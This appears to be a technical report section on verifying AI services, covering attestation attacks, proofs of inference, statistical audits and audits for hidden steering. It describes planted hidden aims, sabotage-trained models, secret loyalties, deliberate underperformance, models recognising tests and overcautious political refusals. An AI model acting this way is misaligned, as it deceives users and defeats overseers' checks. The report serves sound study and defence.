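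In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that current servers can be made to read outdated data from memory. They built a board from $159 of parts that makes the memory ignore chosen writes. The processor can check that data in memory is properly encrypted, but not that it is the latest version, so after an ignored write it reads the old data without detecting an error.

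On Intel TDX, dropping writes to memory is enough to forge an attestation report. When trusted firmware sets up a new table that controls which memory a virtual machine can reach, it first clears the space. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps entries that the attacker prepared. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach the processor's stored measurement of that machine and replace it with the measurement of a legitimate program. The processor signs the false value with its real key. A server could run a model that hides recall notices while the user's phone receives a genuine Intel signature for the published model.

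The attacker needs one brief visit to install the board and must control the server's software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre staff, tampering during delivery, and orders from law enforcement as possible ways to get this access. DDRop also interferes with protected machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the reports were forged on Intel's TDX.

*Mior* (2026), another attack from September, requires no physical access to the server. When an AMD server starts, a security processor sets up a table recording which virtual machine owns each part of memory. Mior redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, so the setup appears to succeed but the real table remains unprotected. Anyone who controls the host software can then change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors,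 lets privileged software read secrets from protected virtual machines but doesn't alter the machines.

Physical attacks matter most when a service's operator also owns the data centre. The owner of a guarded data centre could use DDRop against a server inside it, but a thief who breaks into a phone could not. In Apple's extension, Apple controls the software and Google owns the machines, so tampering would normally require Google staff to act against Apple's instructions. Google's own service, which uses AMD's SEV-SNP for part of its work, has no such division, because Google writes the software, runs the machines and controls physical access to them.

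### Connections that reach the wrong machine

An attacker can also divert the user's data without tampering with the intended server. Many services combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on diversion attacks against this combination. The phone tries to reach a legitimate server, but the attacker silently redirects the connection to a compromised machine. The attestation check can still succeed because it mainly verifies the software rather than the machine running it.

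None of the seven tested methods of tying the attestation report to the connection prevented a client from checking a legitimate server while encrypting its data to a malicious one. The flaw, registered as CVE-2026-33697 with a high severity rating, affects Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The machine that summarises a WhatsApp user's unread messages might therefore not be the one that passed the check.

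*TEE Anchor* (2026) is less pessimistic. It distinguishes diversion from relay attacks, in which an attacker connects to a genuine server and reuses details from the server's report in a separate connection with the victim. If the report includes only a random number, the attacker can do this and read both connections. If it includes the server's certificate, the attacker also needs the server's secret key, which under the paper's assumptions takes a physical attack to obtain. Diversion, too, is then a threat only if the connection ends up at a machine that someone can physically tamper with.

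Under the proposed defence, an organisation endorses particular machines as its own so that the phone can reject all others. Chuang and colleagues similarly report that some services now check a server's location or accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. Apple's hardware ledger could support the same kind of check. These measures make a stolen key much less useful, but they again require the user to trust the data centre's owner, a requirement that attestation was supposed to remove.

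### A misleading model passes every check

Even with perfect hardware, attestation wouldn't show that a filter is honest. Most of these services were built to keep data private. Apple's core requirements are that the service keeps no user data, that technical limits enforce its guarantees, that staff have no special access, that nobody can target a particular user, and that researchers can verify this. None of these requirements covers whether an answer is faithful to its sources.

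Suppose the operator trains its model to treat recall notices from a large advertiser as promotions, then publishes the model's hash and loads the model on genuine hardware. The processor signs the correct measurement, the phone finds it in the public log, and the 40 messages arrive encrypted. Every check passes because the intended software ran, yet the assistant withholds the recall notice.

Publishing everything would help inspectors detect some forms of steering. If the operator wrote "file this company's recalls under promotions" in the assistant's instructions, and the measurement covered those instructions, an inspector could read them. But a preference learned in training is spread across billions of numerical weights, and no inspector can find it by reading them.

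*AEX* (Guan, 2026) is unusually explicit about such limits. AEX adds a signature to each answer from an AI service, tying a hash of the user's request to a hash of the response. People often reach models through resellers, who aren't always honest. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services in which about 46% of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity.

AEX also covers answers that arrive piece by piece. A hash chain links the pieces, so the user's software can detect if someone has removed or reordered pieces, or cut the answer short. If the provider's model listed seven messages, including the recall notice, a reseller couldn't drop the notice without invalidating the signature.

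This doesn't help if the model left the notice out. Guan states that AEX doesn't prove that an answer is true, or that the provider used no hidden instructions, sources or policies. It also doesn't prove which weights produced the answer. Hardware attestation could fill some of these gaps, for example by identifying the exact weights and any instructions that the measurement covers, but it couldn't show whether the answer is true.

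The privacy protections can make dishonesty harder to investigate. Apple's servers delete each request after answering it and keep no general-purpose log, so they have no record of which messages the assistant withheld. Either the phone or a separate protected log, like the one in CORDE, would have to hold that record.

Attestation makes outside testing more useful. Without it, an operator could steer the model that serves users and give testers an unsteered copy. If the same measurement covers the model on every server, a consumer group that sends the service thousands of invented recall notices is testing the same model that sorts the user's mail.

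## Checking the model's computation without trusted hardware

Attestation requires the user to trust the chip maker and everyone who can physically reach the server. Other methods can show which model produced an answer even if the provider controls all the hardware. In most of them, the provider first publishes a commitment to its model, such as the root of a Merkle tree over the weights, so that it can't later pass off a different model as the promised one.

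### Why the auditor can't just run the model again

Suppose an auditor has a copy of the weights, runs the model on the same 40 messages and gets a different list. This doesn't prove the provider cheated, because processors round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounded result. If a processor keeps only four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000 + 0.8, which rounds to 1,001.

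The order depends on the software and on how many requests the server handles at once. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and one changed token changes every later one (Solberg, *Sable*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that answers vary even when the model always picks the most likely token, both on commercial services and on your own machine.

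Models normally pick tokens partly at random, using numbers that software generates from a starting value called a seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for providers that share the seed. The auditor feeds the provider's answer through the model and tests, token by token, whether the same random numbers lead to the same choices. Rounding causes a few mismatches, but a different model causes many more. The method, which is also the subject of *DiFR* (2025), could tell almost perfectly within 300 tokens whether a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits each.

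This works only if the auditor has the weights, the seed and the user's mail. Companies that sell access to closed models don't share their weights, so their users need another way to check the computation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The provider supplies an answer and a proof that the committed weights produced it. The user's software checks the proof against the prompt, the answer and the commitment, without needing the weights or running the model.

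This is possible because checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the provider multiplies A by B and reports C, with one wrong entry (51 should be 50):

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
```

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and multiplies C by them, which gives 167 and 384. Multiplying B by them gives 45 and 61, and multiplying A by that result gives 167 and 379. The second numbers differ, so C is wrong. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 300 million multiplications, while computing C the ordinary way takes a trillion. Solberg's system, Sable, uses a related but more elaborate check. For steps other than multiplication, it looks up values in a fixed table.

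The best-known system is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced in November. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one Nvidia H100 processor proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary computer checks it in about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes but only has to be done once.

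That is still 72 to 94 times the processor time of running the model normally, but proving times have fallen very fast. *DiFR* quoted 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

Sable handles longer inputs. On one processor, it proved the computation of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds and on 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. If the morning's 40 messages averaged 400 tokens, one proof covering them all would take between six and seven minutes. A false proof has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing. However, Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

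Both systems avoid the rounding problem by replacing the model with a version that calculates only in whole numbers, which changes some of its outputs. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, though its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. If the provider keeps serving the ordinary model, some honest answers will differ from the whole-number version's, and the provider won't be able to prove those.

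FlashProve also can't detect an omission at the end of a reply. Solberg, a competitor, points out that a truncated reply passes as a complete one. If the recall notice came last in the assistant's list, the provider could cut it off and still have a valid proof. Sable's proof covers the rule that decides when the model stops writing, so the truncated reply would fail verification.

### Opening random parts of the computation

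A cheaper approach is to make the provider commit to every intermediate result, then check a few that it couldn't predict. In a neural network, the value a of each neuron j depends on the neurons i that feed into it:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the server records the value of every neuron and sends the root of a Merkle tree over this record along with its answer. The verifier picks a random output neuron only after receiving the root. The server then reveals the values of that neuron and all those that feed into it, and the weights between them, with proofs that the values match the root and the weights match the server's commitment to them. The verifier checks the neuron's value by recalculating it, then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and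 repeats the process until it reaches the input.

Checking isolated neurons worked badly because swapping the model often changed only the later layers noticeably. A path through the network always includes those layers, and it ties the answer to the user's actual input. In tests across millions of paths on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, none of the forged records passed. The server's extra work takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for the older proofs that Anchuri and colleagues used as a benchmark.

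The protocol is much weaker against a server that runs the right model and then makes a small change. If the server alters one neuron in a layer of N, a random path includes that neuron with a probability of at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the verifier would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of catching the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave this problem open for language models. The problem is serious for a filter because a small change may be enough to remove one recall notice from a list. The revealed values also leak information about the model.

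*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that checks whole blocks of layers. The provider must hash the numbers that pass between blocks. The client later chooses some blocks, and software reruns each from its recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output. AFTUNE also covers fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a job, so a client can check that the provider used the agreed data. This recording slowed fine-tuning of two language models by 11% to 36%. If a provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random has about a 65% chance of detecting it.

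When the weights are secret, AFTUNE reruns the blocks in a small trusted execution environment at the provider, so it still needs some trusted hardware. An auditor who has the weights could rerun the blocks without it.

The rerun also needs a tolerance for rounding. Jin and colleagues accept a difference between the two results if, relative to their size, it is below a threshold that depends on the number format. With bfloat16, a compact format common in AI, the differences between honest runs were so large that an attacker's changes could fall within the tolerance. With the more precise float32 format, those differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

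*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's project despite its name, sets a separate tolerance for each kind of operation and rechecks each sampled operation from its own recorded inputs, so rounding errors can't build up. The provider serves the ordinary model unchanged and proves in zero knowledge that randomly chosen operations stayed within their tolerances. In about 3.8 million checks of honest computations, no operation exceeded its tolerance.

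By default, the system is designed to catch answers in which the wrong steps account for at least half of the compute. Each random check misses such fraud with a probability of at most ½. The provider's software derives the random choices from its own commitments, so a dishonest provider could keep retrying until the checks miss the fraud. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the total chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, which requires a little over 100 checks. The system makes 105 in each of three groups, or 315 in total. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth would require 2,073 checks in total.

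There is no guarantee below the threshold, so a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song accepts this because the aim is to catch providers that save money by using cheaper models, and a provider that pays for the full computation and then edits the answer saves nothing. This reasoning doesn't cover an operator that hides a recall notice for an advertiser, since that operator can profit without saving on computing.

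Zero-knowledge proofs can still be slow with sampling. Song's prototype took 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, even at a less demanding setting of 153 checks. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports only a single run of sampled proofs on a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Two servers and a weak referee

If two servers run the same model and at least one is honest, a phone can settle a dispute between them. Suppose one server's list includes the recall notice and the other's doesn't. Each server has committed to all its intermediate results. The phone requests the hash of each server's results halfway through the computation. If the hashes match, the servers diverged later; otherwise they had already diverged. The phone then requests the hashes from the middle of the disputed half.

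Each round halves the number of steps left, so 20 rounds are enough for a million steps. When one step remains, the servers reveal its inputs and the weights it uses, and the phone does the calculation itself. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol of this type for AI models.

Running every query on two servers doubles the computation, which is still far less than today's full proofs require. A dishonest provider can get away with a false answer only by corrupting the other server or colluding with it. But both servers need the weights, so a company with a closed model would have to trust an outside organisation with a copy. A second server under the company's own control would add no protection.

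Rounding breaks the basic version of this game. Two honest servers with different processors may disagree at the first addition, and the referee would then blame one of them for a harmless difference. *TAO* (2025) therefore compares whole operations, such as a matrix multiplication, and gives each its own tolerance based on measured differences. Once the dispute has narrowed to one operation, the referee checks whether the result lies within the largest error that floating-point arithmetic allows. If this limit is too loose, a committee votes using the range of errors seen in practice. The losing side of the dispute pays a penalty.

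### Statistical tests of the answers

The remaining method needs nothing from the provider except its ordinary answers. An auditor sends prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the promised model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model.

Honest providers also differ in their settings and hardware. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how likely each answer would be under the reference model, adjusts for differences in randomness settings, and counts the answers that still look very unlikely. It then compares that count with the counts from a range of legitimate setups. The test stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 ordinary honest services. It detected a provider that swapped the model on 10% of requests, using a few hundred test requests that cost cents in fees.

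An earlier test, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), did much worse. When a provider swapped 20% of answers, the test flagged it roughly 5% of the time, about as often as it flagged an honest provider.

A provider can easily evade these tests if it can recognise the auditor's queries and send only those to the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The tests also need a trusted reference copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

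| Method | Overhead | Error rates | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof of the whole computation | 72–94 times normal processor time (FlashProve), 41–50 times (Sable) | A false proof passes about once in 10³¹ tries (Sable) | The cryptography and checking software are sound, and the provider serves the whole-number model |
| Committing and opening random parts | Milliseconds per answer (Anchuri and colleagues), or 11–36% for fine-tuning (AFTUNE) | Swapped models failed in all tests, but one path finds a single altered neuron at most 1 time in N | The provider can't predict the checks, and the verifier may see some weights or uses trusted hardware |
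| Two servers and a referee | One extra run, plus about 20 rounds per dispute over a million steps | No undetected errors with exact arithmetic, but changes within the tolerance can pass | At least one server is honest, and both have the weights |
| Statistical test | A few hundred requests to detect 10% swaps (*API-TAIL*) | An older test missed 20% swaps about 95% of the time | The auditor has a reference model, and the provider can't recognise the auditor |

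### A provider that swaps the model on 1% of queries

Suppose a provider uses the promised model for 99% of queries and a cheaper one for the rest. An auditor picks n past answers at random and demands a full proof that the promised model produced each one. The chance of finding at least one answer from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 50% after 69 checks, 95% after 299 and 99% after 459. If checking an answer from the cheaper model exposed it only one time in ten, reaching 95% would take 2,995 checks.

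Random audits also make it practical to use proofs that require a lot of computation. A provider with a million queries would have to prove only 299 of them, so even if each proof took 94 times as much computation as a normal answer, the proofs would add about 3% to the provider's total computation. The provider would have to commit to every input and answer before the auditor chose which ones to check, and the auditor would have to count a refusal to prove one as a failure.

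A statistical test usually needs about 100 times as many requests to detect swaps in 1% of answers as in 10%, because the number of requests grows with the inverse square of the share swapped. That would mean tens of thousands of requests, and the effect of a 1% swap may still be smaller than the variation that the test has to allow for in honest answers.

These checks, like random inspections of withheld messages, work best against a provider that cheats regularly. They can miss a single false answer, so the user with the pressure cooker would need a proof for the answer given that morning.

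### A valid proof about 39 messages

Even the strongest of these proofs shows only that an answer came from a committed model and a particular input, not that the input was complete or that the model serves the user. If the assistant's software dropped the recall notice before the model read the mail, a proof about the other 39 messages is still valid.

Zero-knowledge proofs can even help conceal steering. Song's system lets a provider commit to a hidden system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, and prove that it used that prompt. The user can check that the provider didn't secretly change the instructions but can't see what they are.

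## Finding hidden steering in an untampered model

Attestation and proofs of computation can show that the promised model ran, but not that it acts in its user's interest. Evidence of hidden steering has to come from the model's behavior, its internals, or the material used to train it.

### Where steering can enter

Steering can start with the text a model learns from. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They then gave an open model, Llama-2-13b, extra training on such material. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political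 questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. This can happen without the company that trains a model intending it or knowing about it.

Fine-tuning gives an operator more control over the model's preferences. The best-documented cases are experiments in which researchers plant a preference and test whether auditors can find it.

Standing instructions are the quickest to change, because the model doesn't have to be retrained. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the instructions for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One question came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). In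 a statement that IT-Online quotes, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies.

Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the company promised to publish Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for incidents around the clock.

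People noticed because the replies were absurd. A prompt change in February 2025 was closer to what a filter could hide. It added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that time too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

An operator can get the same result without any instruction by changing retrieval, the step in which software picks and ranks the documents a model will read. If that step ranks the recall notice below the cut-off, the model can faithfully summarise everything it receives and the user still won't learn that the cooker was recalled.

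Paid placement gives operators a reason to hide steering in a model's answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared what the main assistants had disclosed as of May. ChatGPT could show ads below its answers to Free and Go users. Perplexity said advertisers couldn't pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic had promised that advertisers wouldn't influence Claude's answers. According to the survey, there was no known public documentation of a working service that auctions space inside the answer itself. But users can't confirm this, and *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes rampant speculation among people who believed they were seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's replies.

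The last route for hidden steering is the memory an AI system keeps about its user. Outside companies have already tried to insert mentions of themselves into it through "Summarize with AI" buttons, and an operator could write to it directly.

### Do slanted answers change minds?

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. A control group of 396 people saw only the results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in the summaries was also in the results, so the slant came from what the summaries left out.

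On a six-point scale, the average attitude to the topic was 3.43 in the control group, 3.81 among people who saw a summary of the benefits, and 3.05 among those who saw a summary of the harms. These differences from the control group are about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.25 and 0.27), which researchers usually call small. Summaries of harms also shifted what people intended to do (0.21) and which policies they supported (0.23), while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Moving the summary to the top of the page affected only attitudes.

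When asked afterwards whether the page had included an AI summary, 387 participants (roughly 20%) gave the wrong answer. Excluding them didn't change the pattern. Participants couldn't click on the results, and they answered the survey straight away, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts or how much it would shrink if people read the sources. But a small effect still matters when a filter has billions of users.

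A conversation gives an operator more opportunity to persuade. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

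| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent and no labels | 40.7% | 9.5% |

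The chatbot's wording affected people's choices far more than the order of the list did. Labels made no statistically significant difference. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still picked sponsored books about twice as often as they would by chance, and few could tell they were being steered. The five models in the experiment, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had similar effects.

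The stakes were low, however. When the researchers offered participants a dollar instead of their book, most took the dollar. People with such weak preferences are probably easier to steer than people choosing a medicine.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that twelve models stopped favouring sponsored products when users added a short request (about 30 tokens) for a comparison table, except in a case where the sponsored product was harmful. This defence helps people who know they are comparing options, but the user with the pressure cooker doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

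### What models leave out about politics

Much of the evidence on suppression in real products concerns politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology doesn't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove that government rules caused the difference.

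A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) submitted 646 politically sensitive topics to the Chinese model DeepSeek, and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. But the model's answers often omitted or softened points that appeared in the reasoning it writes out before answering. An audit that counted only blocked replies would have put the suppression rate at about 2%.

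Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, call refusals "hard censorship" and selective omission "soft censorship". They asked 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries, in six languages, about political figures, and found some censorship everywhere, mostly tailored to each company's home audience. The censorship was usually either hard or soft, so a model that never refuses may still be leaving things out. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also found that Meta's Llama 3.1, like DeepSeek R1, refused political requests with negligible malicious intent. Overcautious safety training could explain some of these refusals, but the user still loses the information.

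### Paired queries

The simplest test for hidden steering is to send a model two requests that differ in one respect. Suppose a consumer group suspects that an assistant hides recall notices from a large advertiser. It sets up many pairs of invented mailboxes, identical except that the recall notice names the advertiser in one and a competitor in the other. The assistant treats the two notices alike in all but ten pairs, and in those ten it shows only the competitor's notice. If the name made no difference, the chance of all ten favoring the same company would be 1 in 512.

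That still wouldn't prove that money was the reason. The advertiser may send more junk mail than its competitor, so a model could have learned to distrust its name. The group would have to repeat the test with several advertisers and several similar companies that don't advertise.

Researchers already use this design to test how models treat different people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) invented 11 users, each with three variants that changed only location, age or gender. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) put a sentence such as "I'm gay" or "I'm Muslim" in front of otherwise identical posts by people in distress. It also included "I'm a student" and "I'm a teacher" as controls, because a model might respond differently to any personal detail. A test of recall notices needs similar controls.

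The two requests can also differ in language. Waight and colleagues put the same questions about China's leaders and institutions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine annotators, who didn't know which answer came from which language, rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in a country's own language were also more favourable to its government where the press was less free. This is a correlation, but it fits the Llama experiment.

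Someone has to judge whether two answers differ unfairly, which is harder than checking whether a recall notice appeared. Anthropic tests Claude with pairs of requests from opposite political sides, but Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that the company acknowledges there is no agreed definition of political bias. The results also depend on which model does the grading. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts and sometimes rated a pair as even-handed although one answer only sounded helpful and never dealt with the request, a weakness that would cause graders to miss soft censorship.

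Averages can also mask a narrow preference. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Even if a similar estimate covered commercial bias, a model could hide every recall notice from one company and stay below 0.01%, because so few requests involve recalls.

### Other models, earlier versions and published instructions

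Auditors can also compare a model with its competitors. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers et al., 2026) compared how favourably 19 models described 3,991 political figures. The models differed by region and language, and even American models differed on progressive values. None of them is a neutral standard, so an outlier is only a reason to look closer. The comparison also won't reveal a slant that all the models learned from the same text.

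Comparing a model with its own past avoids part of this problem. An auditor who sends the same thousand requests every day would see a sudden change on one topic, as happened with Grok. A log of model and instruction hashes would then show what the operator had changed at the time. But this method would miss a slant present from the first day.

Publishing the standing instructions, as xAI did, lets anyone check them for a line about white genocide or recall notices. But unless attestation covers the file on GitHub, it may not be the one in use, and even the right file wouldn't reveal a preference the model picked up in training.

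### Searching a model for a planted aim

Researchers use auditing games to test whether audits can detect such preferences. One team gives a model a hidden aim, and others try to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit quirks in its reward model, the software that scores answers during training, for higher scores. This aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Four teams then tried to find the aim. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not. People who audit a commercial filter from outside usually have only the fourth team's kind of access.

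AI agents have since played the same game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, training-data and interpretability tools found the aim in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Anthropic developed the agents on this game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Auditors can use interpretability tools to look for a hidden aim in the long lists of numbers a model computes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains one copy of a model to describe such a list in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewards more accurate reconstructions. With these descriptions but no training data, an auditor found the hidden aim 12% to 15% of the time, whereas it succeeded less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. The descriptions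 sometimes include invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

A test with a single planted aim can't show how well audits work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to confess. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model found the behaviour 35.5% of the time by chatting with the target, and 58.0% of the time when a second model wrote varied opening texts for the target to continue. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse than the opening-text method.

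Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. The best tool found more than 80% of behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. It gave little advantage when models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later reached 83% to 91% on the easier, document-trained group by adjusting the model's internal numbers to make it more honest. Nobody knows which group a real operator's steering would resemble.

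Another approach is to train models to report on themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in many models, then trained one small add-on that gets each model to describe its own planted behaviour. With this add-on, the investigator found 59% of the behaviours in AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best method, but compared with the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report, the improvement would be only about one percentage point.

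On a copy of the model from the 2025 game, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 odd habits, compared with two without it, but it never revealed the aim behind them. Knowing the habit might be enough in the case of recall notices. If a consumer group learns that an assistant plays down one company's safety notices, it can test for that without knowing why the assistant does it.

Such reports can also be false. In an earlier game, ten methods had failed to reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed. The add-on reported this behaviour in 33.0% of responses from those models, but also in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that didn't underperform. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, roughly halved the rate of invented behaviours and detected all seven behaviours they had planted. Their method needs the model and its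 fine-tuning data, which an operator who is hiding something is unlikely to provide.

Companies use similar audits before they release a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person working with an AI agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the three models to hide the sabotage, and two harmless models are too few to estimate how often an audit would wrongly flag a harmless one.

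### Steering confined to one topic or one user

Behavioural tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the requests people might make. If steering affects one request in a million and an auditor sends 10,000 typical requests, the chance that any of them triggers it is about 1%. Even if one did, the auditor would see a single missing notice, which would look like an ordinary mistake.

An auditor with a specific suspicion is far more likely to find hidden steering, because they can test only the relevant inputs, such as recall notices. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that tests of a model's behaviour never exposed a planted loyalty to one politician unless the auditors knew whom it served, but a check of the training data did turn up the examples that had taught it. Auditors of a filter could usefully start with a list of the operator's advertisers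 and business partners.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic used its descriptions of Claude's internal numbers to look for this, and found signs of it in 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions and on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark. Claude never mentioned the suspicion in the destructive-actions test. The rate was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. These readings can be wrong, and a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. But a good result is weaker evidence if the model may have known it was being tested.

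Auditors could make their tests harder to recognise by using real mailboxes. A few hundred volunteers could receive genuine recall notices for products they own, from both advertisers and other companies, and report which ones the assistant showed them. This should reveal steering that affects everyone, but not steering aimed at one person outside the group, since the volunteers' results would look normal. To detect it, that person would need a complete record of the messages withheld from them and someone to read it.

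## Protecting what glasses and headsets display

The model is one of several parts that determine what someone wearing glasses or a headset sees. Even if nobody has secretly steered the model, another app can cover its output, or the software that assembles the picture can leave something out.

### From the camera to the eye

When someone wearing a headset walks towards a door with a high-voltage warning sign, the image of the sign passes through five stages before it reaches their eyes.

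| Stage | What it does | What it must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Records the scene | The frames show what was in front of the camera at that moment |
| Operating system | Starts the device and gives apps access to the camera | Only approved software runs, and no app can read or change another's data |
| Apps | Draw virtual objects, such as a navigation arrow | Each app draws what the filtering policy allows |
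| Compositor | Combines the camera image and virtual content into the final picture | Nothing covers or replaces the sign without permission |
| Display | Turns the picture into light | The eye gets the compositor's picture, unchanged and without much delay |

An uncompromised later stage usually can't repair an earlier failure. If the camera's software has already removed a sign from a door, the compositor will show the door without the sign.

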